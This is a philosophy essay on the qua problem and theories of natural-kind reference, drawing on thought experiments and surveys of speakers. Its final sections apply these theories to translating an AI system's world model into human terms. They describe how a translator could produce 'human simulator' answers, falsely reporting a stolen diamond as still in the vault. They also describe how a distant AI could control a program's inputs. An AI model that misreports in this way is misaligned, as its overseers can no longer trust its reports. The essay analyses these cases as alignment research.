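The test gives the right result for the beaker. The glass would not have broken if the liquid had been cold, but it would have broken even if the liquid had not been acidic. In Adam's case, Deutsch needs it to be true that Adam would not have spoken if the creature had not been an elephant, but would have spoken even if it had not been loud.

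Papic grants both claims for the sake of argument and applies the test to other features of the scene:

| Feature | If it had been missing | Causally relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| The creature is loud | Adam names it anyway | No |
| The creature is an elephant | No naming, on Deutsch's view | Yes |
| The creature is large enough to see | No naming | Yes |
| The creature is near Adam | No naming | Yes |
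| Adam perceives the creature | No naming | Yes |
| Adam intends to name something | No naming | Yes |

The test identifies at least five relevant features for "elephant", which is a problem because the word needs a single referent. The beaker also broke for several reasons, including the heat of the liquid and the thickness of the glass, but nobody expects a breakage to have a single cause.

Papic considers two ways of shortening the list. One is to call the creature's being an elephant "the cause" and the rest background conditions, just as people blame a house fire on a candle and not on the oxygen. But the factor people call the cause depends on their interests, so that choice can't provide an objective basis for reference. The other way is to count only properties of the sample. But this assumes that we already know what Adam's "this" picks out, and it would still leave the creature's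 size and location on the list, since they are also properties of the sample.

Deutsch could fairly reply that Adam was introducing a word for a kind, and that neither a location nor an intention is a kind. This would rule out most of the entries in the table. But something must then make it true that Adam was naming a kind and not just this one creature, and the obvious candidate is what he had in mind.

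The test can also pick out the wrong kind. If a rhinoceros had come through the trees instead, Adam would probably have found it just as strange and given it the same name. If so, the creature's being a large, strange animal was causally relevant and its being an elephant was not, yet nobody thinks "elephant" means "large, strange animal". Papic makes a similar point with a more extreme case, in which Adam has already decided to call the next animal he sees an "elephant", even if it is a mouse. So whether the creature's being an elephant passes the test depends on Adam's intentions. Papic asks why, if intentions matter this much, their content shouldn't fix the reference, as it does in the hybrid theory.

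Miller's account does better with the rhinoceros, because meeting one would have taught Adam to recognise rhinoceroses. But this works only because Miller includes the kind in his description of the effect. If the effect is just that Adam utters a certain sound, too many different animals could have caused it. An ability to recognise elephants is specific enough, but we still have to explain what makes that ability about elephants.

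### The property that explains the others

Reinikainen accepts that an act of naming has many causes. He looks for the property that explains the sample's other properties, rather than for a single relevant cause. Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020), in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory*, argue that kinds, however complicated, are typically unified by such core properties, and that these properties are essential to the kinds. Reinikainen uses this idea to explain reference.

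Water's molecular structure is a super-explanatory property because it explains the boiling point, the freezing point and why so many things dissolve in water. For cats, Reinikainen thinks the property combines their genetic material with their evolutionary history, given the right environment to grow up in. Godman and colleagues give the main role to evolutionary history.

Suppose someone points at a cat and says, "I name that kind of thing 'cat'." On Reinikainen's account, the causes run as follows:

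being a cat → whiskers, hunting, cuteness → the act of naming.

The speaker perceives and responds to the properties in the middle, but the word refers to the property that explains them. Having whiskers doesn't explain why the animal is a cat, since a tiger cub has whiskers too. If cats turned out to be demons, "cat" would refer to whatever explained their whiskers and hunting. If nothing did, as Reinikainen believes of witches, the word would have no referent.

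This is a better response to Papic's list than Deutsch's. Adam's intention, the creature's location and the light that reached his eyes all helped to cause the naming, but none of them explains why the creature has a trunk, tusks and large ears. Reinikainen can therefore allow any number of causes, including all the intermediate ones, as long as only one property explains most of what Adam perceived.

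We still need to know why "cat" doesn't refer to felines or mammals. Reinikainen reports an objection from an anonymous reviewer, who pointed out that being a feline and being a mammal are super-explanatory as well, only for different sets of properties. His reply compares four sets. Let A be all the properties that someone can perceive in this particular cat. Let C be the properties in A that its being a cat explains, F those that its being a feline explains, and M those that its being a mammal explains. Each set contains the next:

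A ⊃ C ⊃ F ⊃ M.

Suppose A has ten members. Being a mammal explains why the cat has fur, has a warm body and suckles her kittens. Being a feline explains these three properties and also her retractable claws, rough tongue and short muzzle. Being a cat explains all six, as well as her small size, slit pupils and miaow. None of the three kinds explains the tenth property, a torn ear. So C has nine members, F has six and M has three. Only being a cat explains the vast majority of A, so the word refers to cats.

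Godman and colleagues describe a super-explanatory property as one that explains all of a kind's common properties, though they leave open whether it must explain every one. Reinikainen requires it to explain only the vast majority, especially of those that are easy to perceive.

The result depends on which properties are in A. Reinikainen's own examples are having whiskers, being a predator and being cute. A tiger cub has all three, so being a feline would explain them about as well as being a cat does. The argument needs a longer list, with enough properties that distinguish cats from other felines.

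The reviewer also objected that causes alone could never ground words like "animal". Reinikainen answers that they could if the speaker perceived many different species and called each an "animal". Being an animal might then explain most of the properties the speaker perceived. On this account, people can name cats before they have a word for animals.

### Kinds narrower than cats

Reinikainen excludes felines and mammals because being a cat explains more. But a narrower kind may explain even more. If the cat is a Siamese, being a Siamese explains everything that being a cat explains, and also the blue eyes, pale coat and dark ears. If the word refers to whatever explains the most, "cat" then refers only to Siamese cats. If a property needs only to explain the vast majority, being a cat and being a Siamese may both qualify, and Reinikainen's rule gives no way to choose between them.

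Reinikainen asks in a footnote whether a set of perceived properties could have more than one super-explanatory property, and how reference would then be fixed. He leaves the question for further study, though he thinks many kinds, including cats, have only one. The Siamese example suggests that the problem may be common.

Multiple grounding could help by excluding the narrower kinds. If people also apply the word to tabbies, being a Siamese no longer explains what the samples have in common. Reinikainen's rule would exclude the wider kinds, and the combination is promising because neither part needs a description. But we would have to explain why speakers applied the same word to a tabby. If they did so because they already took the word to cover all cats, their understanding of the word helps fix the kind. If they did so because tabbies and Siamese cats look alike to people, the kind depends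 partly on how human perception works.

An animal could also have some parts of Reinikainen's super-explanatory property without the others. Putnam imagined animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have a silicon-based chemistry, and he thought that whether they are tigers depends on the context. Reinikainen says they are not, because they lack the super-explanatory property of our tigers. But suppose biologists built an animal with a cat's genes and no cats among its ancestors. It would be a cat if genes determine the kind, but not if evolutionary history does. Reinikainen deliberately avoids taking a side in the dispute about biological kinds, so his account doesn't settle whether "cat" would apply to this animal.

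Schloeder doubts that the original samples can settle all such questions on any causal theory. Miller, Deutsch and Reinikainen all assume that a successful grounding ties a word to one underlying nature, which determines what else the word applies to. Schloeder contrasts this assumption with the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's idea of open texture, that a word's meaning can leave its application undecided in unforeseen cases. For example, speakers had no need for "mother" to distinguish the woman who produces the egg from the woman who carries the child until medicine allowed them to be different women.

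One of Schloeder's biological examples, taken from Joseph LaPorte, is a problem for Reinikainen. In the 1990s some biologists claimed that primates were more closely related to mice and rats than guinea pigs were, and concluded that guinea pigs were not rodents. LaPorte thinks that, given how "rodent" had been used before, neither this conclusion nor its opposite was quite right or quite wrong. Suppose the biologists had been correct about the family tree, and that people had grounded "rodent" in mice, rats and guinea pigs. Any ancestor common to all three would also have been an ancestor of primates, so descent from it would hardly explain why all three have teeth suited to gnawing. Reinikainen would then have to say either that "rodent" had no referent or that the guinea pigs were stray samples, like a little fool's gold in a batch of gold. The second answer is reasonable if few of the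 samples were guinea pigs, but less so if many were.

This is only moderately strong evidence against him, because he claims that causes alone can fix the reference of some words, and "rodent" may not be one of them. But it suggests that his account works best where nature has one sharp division at about the level people notice.

### What the speaker contributes

Reinikainen's account has no sortal, but it does rely on what the speaker perceives. Sometimes he means the properties that the speaker readily perceives when naming the sample, and sometimes all the sample's perceivable properties. The difference can change what a word refers to. Someone who glimpses a warm, furry shape at dusk and names it perceives mainly properties that being a mammal would explain. If only the properties perceived at the time count, the new word refers to mammals.

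It would be strange for a word's reference to depend so heavily on the light, so it seems better to count everything perceivable. But then we have to specify who is perceiving. A microscope reveals a great many features of a cat's skin and blood that all mammals share. If A includes these too, being a mammal may explain the vast majority of A, and being a feline and being a cat will too, so the wider kinds are no longer excluded. Cats are the only candidate because human eyes and ears detect many of the differences between cats and lions, but very little of the cell biology they share.

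The speaker's viewpoint therefore matters after all, through the senses rather than through a description. The speaker doesn't have to classify the animal or believe anything about its whiskers. In Mallon's story, Adam's sortal "animal species" was false of the robot, but the robot still had whatever visible shape made Adam respond to it. A theory that relies on human senses can still be purely causal, because the senses are part of the causal process. It also keeps its main advantage over the hybrid theory, because a mistaken classification can't prevent the word from referring. But it makes reference depend on the senses, and probably the attention, of the people who introduce a word, as well as on the structure of the sample.

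Papic's objection to Miller may apply here too. If perceiving whiskers means representing them as whiskers, then a mental state that is already about something helps to fix what the word is about. Reinikainen describes the perceived properties as causes of the naming, so he might avoid the objection by counting a property as perceived if it affected the speaker through the senses, whether or not the speaker represented it correctly. The set would then have to leave out properties such as the animal's distance, which also affect the senses. But including a few of these would do little harm, since the super-explanatory property only has to explain most of the set.

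The phrase "that kind of thing" is closer to a description because, although "thing" excludes nothing, "kind" excludes the individual cat as the referent. The cat and its perceived properties may be exactly the same whether a speaker names the animal, its kind or its colour, so the cat's super-explanatory property cannot explain which of these the speaker names. Papic raises a similar objection to Maddy: if the most natural property a speaker can detect always becomes the referent, it is hard to see how people ever name anything else.

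Reinikainen's proposal is probably most defensible as a default. When someone introduces a word for a kind with nothing more specific in mind, the word refers to the kind that explains most of what they perceive. A speaker who wants to name a wider kind or a colour can override the default, plausibly with a sortal. This would resemble Reimer's suggestion that people name whole objects by default. It would also make false sortals less damaging than they are on Devitt and Sterelny's theory, because many speakers could ground a word without relying on a sortal.

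Reinikainen acknowledges that his account doesn't solve every version of the qua problem. A temporary slice of the cat's super-explanatory property would presumably affect the speaker in the same way as the whole property, so his account cannot explain why "cat" doesn't refer to the slice. He hopes that a different causal solution will be found, or that Deutsch is right to treat this as part of a general puzzle about causation. He also limits his proposal to kinds that people can observe, such as elephants, kangaroos, gold and water. He accepts that speakers need descriptions for highly theoretical terms like "electron", and he explains why "phlogiston" fails to refer in the same way as hybrid theorists do.

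## What experiments on speakers' usage show

Most of the evidence so far consists of philosophers' verdicts on invented cases such as robot cats and fake sparrows. These verdicts conflict, and many of the philosophers who gave them were defending theories of reference. If the right translation of "water" is whatever in the machine's world model tracks the referent of the human word, a theory of reference should fit how people in general apply the word. Ordinary conversation rarely shows which theory fits better, because almost everything that looks and behaves like water is mostly H2O, so a descriptivist and a causal theorist would expect people to talk about it the same way. Psychologists and philosophers have therefore written stories in which a thing's description conflicts with its nature or history, and recorded what people say about the thing.

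### Two sorts of people or two sorts of information

Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, used stories about kinds, including an invented disease called "tyleritis". Participants read about two speakers who used the word, then judged whether both speakers were thinking about the same disease. The speakers associated either the same description or different descriptions with the word, and their uses of it had either the same causal origin or different ones. The table compares participants' answers with those a pure descriptivist and a pure causal theorist should give.

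| Description | Causal origin | Pure descriptivist | Pure causal theorist | Participants answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Yes | Yes | 98% |
| Different | Same | No | Yes | 44% |
| Same | Different | Yes | No | 53% |
| Different | Different | No | No | 2% |

These percentages alone would fit a population in which 44% of participants were pure causal theorists and the other 56% were pure descriptivists. In that population, 44% would answer "yes" when only the origin matched, and 56% would when only the description matched. The second figure is very close to the 53% in the table.

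If each participant used only descriptive or only causal information, anyone who answered "yes" to one of the two mixed cases should have answered "no" to the other. But Genone and Lombrozo found no significant correlation between the answers. If the answers were independent, about 23% of participants would say "yes" to both cases and 26% would say "no" to both, so about half would give a pair of answers that fits neither pure theory. Genone and Lombrozo conclude that most people use both kinds of information.

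In a second experiment, they gave more detail about where each speaker's word came from, and the results were similar. Across the two experiments, they found no reliable difference between natural kinds and nominal kinds, whose members have little in common beyond a definition. This is surprising because a description theory looks most plausible for nominal kinds.

Genone and Lombrozo describe their results as support for a hybrid theory, but it differs from Devitt and Sterelny's, which requires a description only from the people who ground a word. In the tyleritis stories, the descriptions are held by two ordinary users of the word. A theory that lets those descriptions help determine reference is much closer to descriptivism than Devitt and Sterelny's.

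### Asking about reference and observing usage

Participants who are asked whether two speakers are thinking about the same disease have to give an opinion about reference. Devitt and Porter (2021) object in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* that being able to use a word doesn't make someone a reliable judge of what it refers to. They think theories of reference should be tested against usage, meaning what people say when they use the word themselves.

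Experiments on names give some reason for this distrust. In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues adapted Kripke's story about John, who has heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, Schmidt did the work and Gödel took the credit. Participants were asked which man John is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel". Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood later found that the answers depended heavily on the wording. With the original question, 39% gave the causal theorist's answer, that John is talking about the man who took the credit. That fell to 22% when the question emphasised what John knew and rose to 57% when it emphasised what the narrator knew. Toorman and Haukioja go further in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, arguing from their own experiments that answers to such stories never measured what researchers thought they measured.

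Many researchers instead ask participants whether a sentence containing the word is true. Devitt and Porter count this as a test of usage, since calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it. They consider it imperfect, though, because the experimenter has chosen the words, and they prefer elicited production, in which participants write their own sentences.

### The catoblepas

In Devitt and Porter's story, biologists in the Middle Ages described an animal they called "catoblepas". It was supposedly like a bull, with scales on its back, poisonous breath and a head so heavy that it always hung down. No such animal has ever existed. Historians later discover that the biologists had been watching wildebeests and had, for example, mistaken their rough manes for scales. A descriptivist should say that there were never any catoblepas, while a causal theorist should say that catoblepas are wildebeests,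 which the biologists described badly.

Devitt and Sterelny's theory gives the same answer as the pure causal theory here. The biologists saw the animals and correctly thought of them as a kind of animal, so their grounding should have succeeded despite the mistakes about scales and breath. Any descriptivist answers are therefore equally a problem for both theories.

In the first test, 80 people read the story and wrote what, if anything, textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Thirty answers treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 treated them as non-existent. Devitt and Porter discarded the other 27 as irrelevant or unclear, including one that said the animals were really wildebeests "so there is no such thing as Catoblepas". The 30 to 23 split is consistent with chance. Devitt and Porter had hoped to vindicate the causal theory, so they are less likely to have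 read the answers too favourably to descriptivism.

Next they asked other participants to judge one sentence each. Of 38 people, 34 agreed that catoblepas "were real animals that were falsely described in the Middle Ages". Of another 40, 33 agreed that catoblepas "did not really exist". People tend to agree with whatever they are shown, but Devitt and Porter cite an average effect of only about 10%. In an earlier study of names by Devitt and Nicolas Porot, 95% of participants resisted the descriptivist statement about "Tsu Ch'ung Chih", whereas only 17.5% resisted the one about catoblepas.

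In a third test, 62 people judged both statements, one after the other. Thirty accepted both and one rejected both. A separate group of 40 saw the two statements together and could choose either or both. Twenty-two chose only the statement that catoblepas existed, 16 chose only the statement that they did not, and two chose both. This group's average confidence was 8.1 out of 10.

Devitt and Porter suspect that many participants were confused. But one person who accepted both sentences explained that "the creature as described did not exist", although the animal the description was based on did. This may be a sensible reading of two sentences that only appear to contradict each other. Other explanations are harder to follow, such as the suggestion that the name described a real animal, "just a different one".

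The experiment also has a more basic weakness, which Devitt and Porter call the Faulty Test Hypothesis. Participants had never seen the word "catoblepas", so it had no established meaning in their language, and they had to guess how the experimenters meant it. The same objection applies to "tyleritis". Devitt and Porter still regard the answers as indirect evidence, because people would presumably guess a kind of meaning that familiar biological words have. This seems reasonable, though participants might have treated the word like "unicorn" instead of "tiger". Some people in a pilot test took the catoblepas to be a mythical beast, and Devitt and Porter revised the story to prevent this.

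### A different rule for different words

Devitt and Porter conclude that no single theory fits all natural kind terms. They suggest that people introduce some terms to explain things and others mainly for practical purposes. Biologists use "echidna" for animals with a certain ancestry or inner nature, whatever they look like, so a causal theory fits. "Predator" is also a scientific word, but it applies to anything that preys on other animals, so a description may be enough to determine what it refers to.

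Experiments on everyday words like "water" and "salmon" favour a theory on which both deep properties and familiar observable ones help determine what a word refers to. "Whale" may be another example. The philosopher John Dupré observes that people don't call dolphins whales, and that the reason is their size rather than their biology.

This account of why words might differ is plausible, but the catoblepas experiments do little to establish it. They tested only one word, which was unfamiliar to participants. The classification of other words rests mostly on what biologists already know and on reflection about what people use words for. Devitt and Porter themselves say future tests should cover a range of words that participants already use.

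### One meaning or two

Ambiguity could also explain the mixed answers. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that a natural kind term sometimes has a causal reading and sometimes a descriptivist one, depending on the conversation. On their view, "water" has two established meanings, and only one of them determines what it refers to on any particular occasion. This differs from the sort of hybrid theory that Devitt and Porter discuss, on which "water" has a single meaning to which causal and descriptive factors both contribute every time. When those factors conflict, there may be no fact about whether the word applies.

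"Fruit" is a fairly clear case of ambiguity. Martí points out in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that it applies to tomatoes in botany but not in cooking, and that Greek has separate words for the two uses. To show that "water" is ambiguous in the same way, we would need to find two regular patterns of use. People should switch between them when the setting changes, and recognise both meanings when someone points them out. If the hybrid theory is right, the setting should matter less, and individual people should give hesitant or intermediate judgements about borderline samples.

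Some results support the view that kind terms are ambiguous. Nichols and his colleagues found that people gave fewer descriptivist answers about catoblepas if they had first read about early scientists with many false beliefs about triceratops. People also tended to agree that "catoblepas are wildebeests" while denying that "catoblepas exist", even when the two sentences appeared side by side. Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe asked participants about a fish that scientists had made by altering the genes of salmon. Participants were more willing to call it a salmon in a legal setting than in a scientific one. Devitt and Porter consider this one of the best experiments because the word was familiar and the story was realistic.

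Other results count against ambiguity. Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues asked people whether an earlier judgement that two substances were the same had been correct. Only 17% chose the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", while 48% said no and 22% said yes. Devitt and Porter add that ordinary speakers show no sign of regularly meaning one thing or the other by "water". Someone who says that there is water in the Hoover Dam says something true on both readings and probably has neither in mind.

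In *General Terms, Hybrid Theories and Ambiguity*, Martí (2015) prefers the view that general terms are ambiguous to a hybrid theory, and doubts that a hybrid theory is coherent. Martí thinks causal theorists can accept the ambiguity without giving anything up, since they never denied that a word might also have a descriptive use.

### Twin Earth and its reverse

*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports a larger test of the ambiguity theory. Six hundred participants read about newly discovered samples that looked exactly like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, such as a water-like liquid that was not H2O. None of the three sets of questions produced the pattern the ambiguity theory predicts. The answers fitted the view that underlying essence alone determines whether something belongs to a natural kind.

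But every sample in these stories had the right appearance, so the experiment could not show that appearance is irrelevant. If people required both the right structure and the right appearance, they would also have refused to call the new liquid water. To test whether people require both, researchers need samples with the right structure and the wrong appearance.

Jussi Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jylkkä had already used both sorts of story in a study of five familiar kind terms. They found strong evidence that a sample must share the kind's deep structure, and they concluded that it must also have the familiar observable properties to some extent. In their reversed story about water, H2O on another planet is, for some mysterious reason, a greenish solid up to about 800°C. Devitt and Porter object that this unexplained difference gives participants good reason to suspect that the substance's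 underlying nature is different too, whatever its formula. They recommend using animals, since a strange environment could easily explain why a tiger grew up looking unlike other tigers.

The same study found that the more closely a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more willing people were to include it. Devitt and Porter think this gradual pattern may favour a hybrid theory over its rivals. The evidence would be stronger if each person's answers changed gradually, since a smooth average could come from many people who each switch abruptly at a different point.

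### Rice for an allergic friend

In 2023 Devitt and Porter tested two real plant names, "rice" and "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle". As Martí reports, participants read about a synthetic seed with the look, taste and nutritional content of rice but completely different genes. In one version a laboratory assistant takes some to a restaurant, where the chef serves it, and in the other to a botany class. Most answers about whether it was rice agreed with the causal theory, but a substantial minority were descriptivist, more of them in the botany class version than in the restaurant version. For "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle", the name of a plant of no practical interest to most people, the results supported the causal theory. Devitt and Porter concluded that practical interest, not the setting, explains the variation, which is a problem for Tobia and colleagues' explanation of the salmon results.

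Martí doubts that such answers reveal what people really think. When Martí asks students whether pigs would fly if we called birds "pigs", about 80% say yes. After a short discussion they see that renaming birds wouldn't give pigs wings, which they presumably knew all along. Experimenters usually collect only the first reaction. Little is at stake in their stories either, so Martí imagines ordering food for a friend with severe allergies who can safely eat rice, a case where few people would order the synthetic seed without further tests.

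The allergy example shows that the genetic difference matters, but it may not show what "rice" refers to. A cautious person might avoid a new variety of rice for the same reason while still calling it rice. A detail from the experiment supports Martí better. Several participants thought they were supposed to judge whether the chef had acted legally or morally, so Devitt and Porter had to reword the story. If "rice" had always covered the new seed, it is unclear why serving it as rice would seem wrong.

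Martí also thinks that descriptivist answers are less damaging to Kripke and Putnam than the experimenters suppose. Descriptivists said that reference always needs an identifying description. To refute them, causal theorists only had to show that some words refer without one, so they can accept that "rice" sometimes refers by description. And even if people used "rice" for both seeds, as they use "jade" for two minerals, the seeds would still be of two different kinds. This defence works well for causal theories of particular words, but it doesn't help someone who wants one rule for translating every human term, because that person has to know which words refer by description.

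Even a perfect survey would leave part of the translation undecided, because the experimenters choose the alternatives. Participants can reject a liquid that isn't H2O without having a view on whether "water" stands for the pure compound or for the mixture in a lake. None of these stories tests how broad a kind a word covers, which the sortal was supposed to determine. Devitt and Porter mention that biologists use "echidna" for a whole family of three genera. A settler who named the animal under the sortal "animal species" would have named only one species in that family. That sortal seemed to give the right referent, but the referent it gives is too narrow for the word as biologists now use it.

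## Matching a human term to a variable in a machine's world model

Even if we knew what "echidna" or "diamond" refers to, we would still have to find the variable that represents it in the machine's world model. Devitt and Sterelny wrote about people, and nobody seems to have published a version of their hybrid theory for the variables of an AI system. The matching rule below is an extrapolation from that theory, and the theory's defenders might not accept it.

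### A rule with two conditions

Suppose the machine's world model is a causal graph, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. This is an idealisation, because a neural network doesn't come divided into variables, and there may be several equally good ways to divide it, or none. Suppose also that the graph covers some of the occasions on which people grounded the word, such as a jeweller holding up a stone and calling it a "diamond". The rule then has four steps:

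1. List the candidate variables, including functions of several variables.
2. Let C be the candidates on which the groundings depend. A candidate belongs to C if some change to it in the model would have changed what the speakers did.
3. Let S be the candidates that satisfy the speakers' sortal, here "kind of mineral".
4. If exactly one candidate belongs to both C and S, translate the word as that candidate.

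In symbols, the translation of "diamond" is the only member of C ∩ S. The table applies the rule to a few candidates from the jeweller's workshop.

| Candidate variable | Does the grounding depend on it? | Is it a kind of mineral? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon in a diamond lattice | Yes | Yes |
| Light travelling from the stone to the jeweller's eye | Yes | No |
| The lamp over the workbench | Yes | No |
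| The jeweller's opinion of the stone | Yes | No |
| Quartz in the workshop walls | No | Yes |

Only the carbon lattice passes both tests. More groundings would rule out the lamp even without the sortal, since people have also named diamonds in daylight. They would not rule out the light or the speaker's opinion, which are involved in every grounding.

The phrase "some change" in the second step is deliberately lenient. A stricter test would replace the stone with a perfect lookalike and check whether the jeweller still said "diamond". If the jeweller did, the grounding would depend on the stone's appearance and not on its lattice. We would then translate "diamond" as something like "looks like a diamond", which would give us the human simulator's answers. On the lenient test, the lattice belongs to C because the jeweller would have had nothing to name if the stone had been removed. But this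 test makes C very large, so the sortal has to exclude many candidates, and it remains open whether it ever leaves exactly one.

### Pictures of diamonds and fourfold bonds

The two conditions have appeared separately in AI alignment research on an imaginary program called a diamond maximiser. The program has unlimited computing power, and its only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. We can measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. But if the program's world model can be any code that predicts its camera feed, there is no general method for finding the carbon atoms in it.

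One suggestion is to restrict the program to models that at least represent what causes what. It could then look for diamonds as "the causes of pictures of diamonds", or as "things that are bound to four similar things".

The first of these phrases is purely causal and picks out too many things, since photographers, cameras and lamps are also among the causes of pictures of diamonds. A program advanced enough to reason about other AI systems faces a stranger problem. If a distant AI predictably ran simulations of this program, the most probable cause of the program's camera feed could be whatever the distant AI chose. Adding a sortal such as "mineral" would help, since a computer running a simulation is not a mineral.

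The second phrase is purely descriptive. It includes nothing about the word's history, and it is also true of silicon, whose atoms form the same lattice as diamond's.

Using both phrases together would give us a small hybrid theory, but the silicon in a digital camera would also meet both conditions. The camera's sensor is a silicon crystal, and every digital picture of a diamond depends on it. We could exclude the silicon by specifying that each atom has six protons, or by including groundings by people who saw diamonds with their own eyes. The second option seems better because it doesn't require the people who introduced the word to know any chemistry.

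If several things in the model still match, the program could ask its programmers which one they meant instead of pursuing a weighted mixture of them. Asking is sensible in translation too, as long as somebody can describe the candidates in terms the programmers understand.

### Testing whether a variable is a mineral

A program might be able to check whether something is bound to four similar things. It is much less clear how to check whether a variable satisfies "mineral", because the variables have no English labels. To decide which of them belong to S, we need to know what "mineral" corresponds to in the machine's model, which is the same sort of question as the one about "diamond". Applying the matching rule to "mineral" requires a broader sortal, such as "solid", which we then have to find in the model as well.

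This circle resembles the regress about how sortals get their own referents, but it is harder to escape. Devitt and Sterelny could end their regress with a perceptual state that has the biological function of representing something, whether or not the speaker knows this. Someone translating a world model has to apply the sortal to each candidate, so they can't rely on a fact that nobody has discovered.

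Developers could not rely on people's answers to distinguish a variable for the carbon lattice from a variable for looking like a diamond. They might show people pairs of scenes that differ in the value of one variable and ask whether the minerals differ. But in any scene that people can judge correctly, the two variables would produce the same footage, so people would give the same answer about both.

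A more promising approach is to restate the sortal as a structure that the machine can check. Most minerals are crystals, whose atoms repeat in an orderly pattern, and whether an arrangement repeats is a mathematical question. The discussion of the diamond maximiser describes a more detailed search for carbon, in which the program would look for an object W made of three kinds of smaller part, X, Y and Z, with six of each kind close together. Each W would also have to share some of its Xs with four other Ws, arranged around it in a tetrahedron. The program doesn't need the words "electron", "proton" and "neutron" to find the Xs, Ys and Zs. It does still need to find "part of", "close to" and "shared" in its model, so this approach reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it.

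Unrelated things can share the same structure. Without its labels, a model of the solar system could be mistaken for a model of an atom. The causal condition helps rule out such false matches, because few of the unrelated things will have caused anyone to say "diamond".

A more serious limitation is that the structural test works only for kinds whose structure we already know. Nobody could write such a test for "pet" or "promise", and a messy world model may contain no atomic positions to check. The people who first grounded "diamond" were thinking of a stone, not a repeating lattice. That test comes from later science, so it is closer to Iikawa and Sasaki's core causal description than to Devitt and Sterelny's sortal. If the machine has replaced our physics with its own, the test may fit nothing in its model, as happens to an imaginary agent that can care only about indivisible atoms.

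Developers could instead translate the broadest categories first, such as "solid" and "living thing", then use these as sortals for narrower words. People ground broad words in such varied samples that fewer variables are common to all of them. A pebble, a table and an ice cube are all solid, but they don't share a colour or a crystal structure. Reinikainen similarly suggested that people could ground "animal" by perceiving many different species. Children seem to learn words in the opposite order, but developers can choose which words to translate first.

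The first word would still have to be translated without a sortal, and C alone is too large to provide a translation. Developers could use Reinikainen's super-explanatory properties here, choosing the variable that explains most of the features people perceived in the samples. They could estimate this by changing each variable in the model and counting the features that change with it. The hybrid rule would then rest on a purely causal base, which is roughly what the regress argument implied about human words.

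This route seems the better of the two for everyday words, but it is fragile. If developers match "solid" to a variable for looking solid on camera, their translations of "mineral" and "diamond" may be wrong as a result, and people could not discover the mistake from any scene they can check.

### Translations that make every answer true

We could also avoid the question of order by translating all the words at once, choosing the translation that makes the largest number of human statements true. This would apply descriptivism to a whole vocabulary. Alignment researchers have discussed, in connection with the SmartVault, an argument from mathematical logic that shows why this is not enough.

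Suppose a human teacher has answered many questions about the vault, and a translation assigns each word in those answers to something in the predictor's net. Even if the translator is honest, meaning that it always reports what the net represents according to its translation, many translations may make all of the teacher's answers true, and only one is the translation we intended. A scrambled translation might assign "diamond" to the predictor's representation of an egg and "vault" to its representation of a refrigerator. If the egg was in the refrigerator in exactly those training scenes in which the diamond was in the vault, this translation passes every test. If a thief later takes the diamond while the egg stays in the refrigerator, the translator will report that the diamond is still in the vault.

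More training scenes would eliminate a coincidence like this one, and few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure, but there is a more general way to produce a scrambled translation. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that for any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, some interpretation makes them all true. A translator could learn to predict what the teacher will say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true, and a large net would provide plenty of material for this. The translator would be honest in the sense above, yet it would give the human simulator's answers. Training would even favour it over the intended translation whenever the teacher made a mistake, because the teacher's mistaken sentence is false on the intended translation.

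The causal condition in the matching rule excludes many of these translations. Eggs played no part in causing jewellers to say "diamond", so the egg variable is not in C, even if matching it to "diamond" would make many sentences true. This works only if developers determine C by intervening on the model, changing a variable and observing what happens to the others. If they only required the sentence "diamonds cause people to say 'diamond'" to be true, a scrambled translation could meet the requirement by reinterpreting "cause" as well.

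The philosopher Timothy Williamson reached a similar conclusion about interpreting people. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, retell his example of Alex, who believes that faces reveal character. Alex looks at Bea and decides that she has three character traits. She has none of them, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, has all three. If we should interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true, Alex's word "she" refers to Ceres, which is absurd. Williamson proposes that we should maximise a person's knowledge instead. Alex knows that Bea is standing in front of him because he can see her, whereas studying faces gives him no knowledge of anyone's character, so "she" refers to Bea. A translation that assigns "diamond" to eggs goes wrong in the same way, because it makes people's sentences true without connecting them to anything people could know about.

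### What the machine's variables are about

So far we have assumed that we know what each of the machine's variables represents, such as the carbon lattice. In a real network, a variable would be some pattern of numbers, and something has to make that pattern represent the lattice rather than its appearance. The matching rule connects a human word to a variable, so we also need a second theory to connect the variable to the world.

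Cappelen and Dever adapt Kripke's causal theory of reference to explain what the outputs of AI systems are about. In their example, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550, and she wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Programmers trained the network on past borrowers whom people had labelled as high or low risk, and adjusted it to bring its outputs closer to the labels. On their account, this training anchors the output to the property of being high risk, much as a baptism ties a name to its bearer. We could not discover this link by inspecting the network's calculations. The same underlying program could have become one for judging people's political affiliation if it had been trained on different data.

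But the labels do not determine which property the output represents. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mistakenly labels three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The property shared by all the borrowers labelled high risk is then *being high risk or being one of A, B and C*. Cappelen and Dever consider the view that the output represents the property Pat intended to mark. On that view, Pat's thoughts determine the property, as a speaker's sortal does in the hybrid theory.

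The scoring method used in training might matter too. Suppose the network gives a high-risk borrower only a 1% chance of being high risk. If it lowers that to 0.1%, its penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score but by 50% under the log-loss score. Suppose also that the network is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators, and that it represents the simplest property on which it reliably scores well. That property could be *being high risk* under one score and *being a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk person who is not one* under the other. So the qua problem, which arose earlier for a kitten, also arises for a training set.

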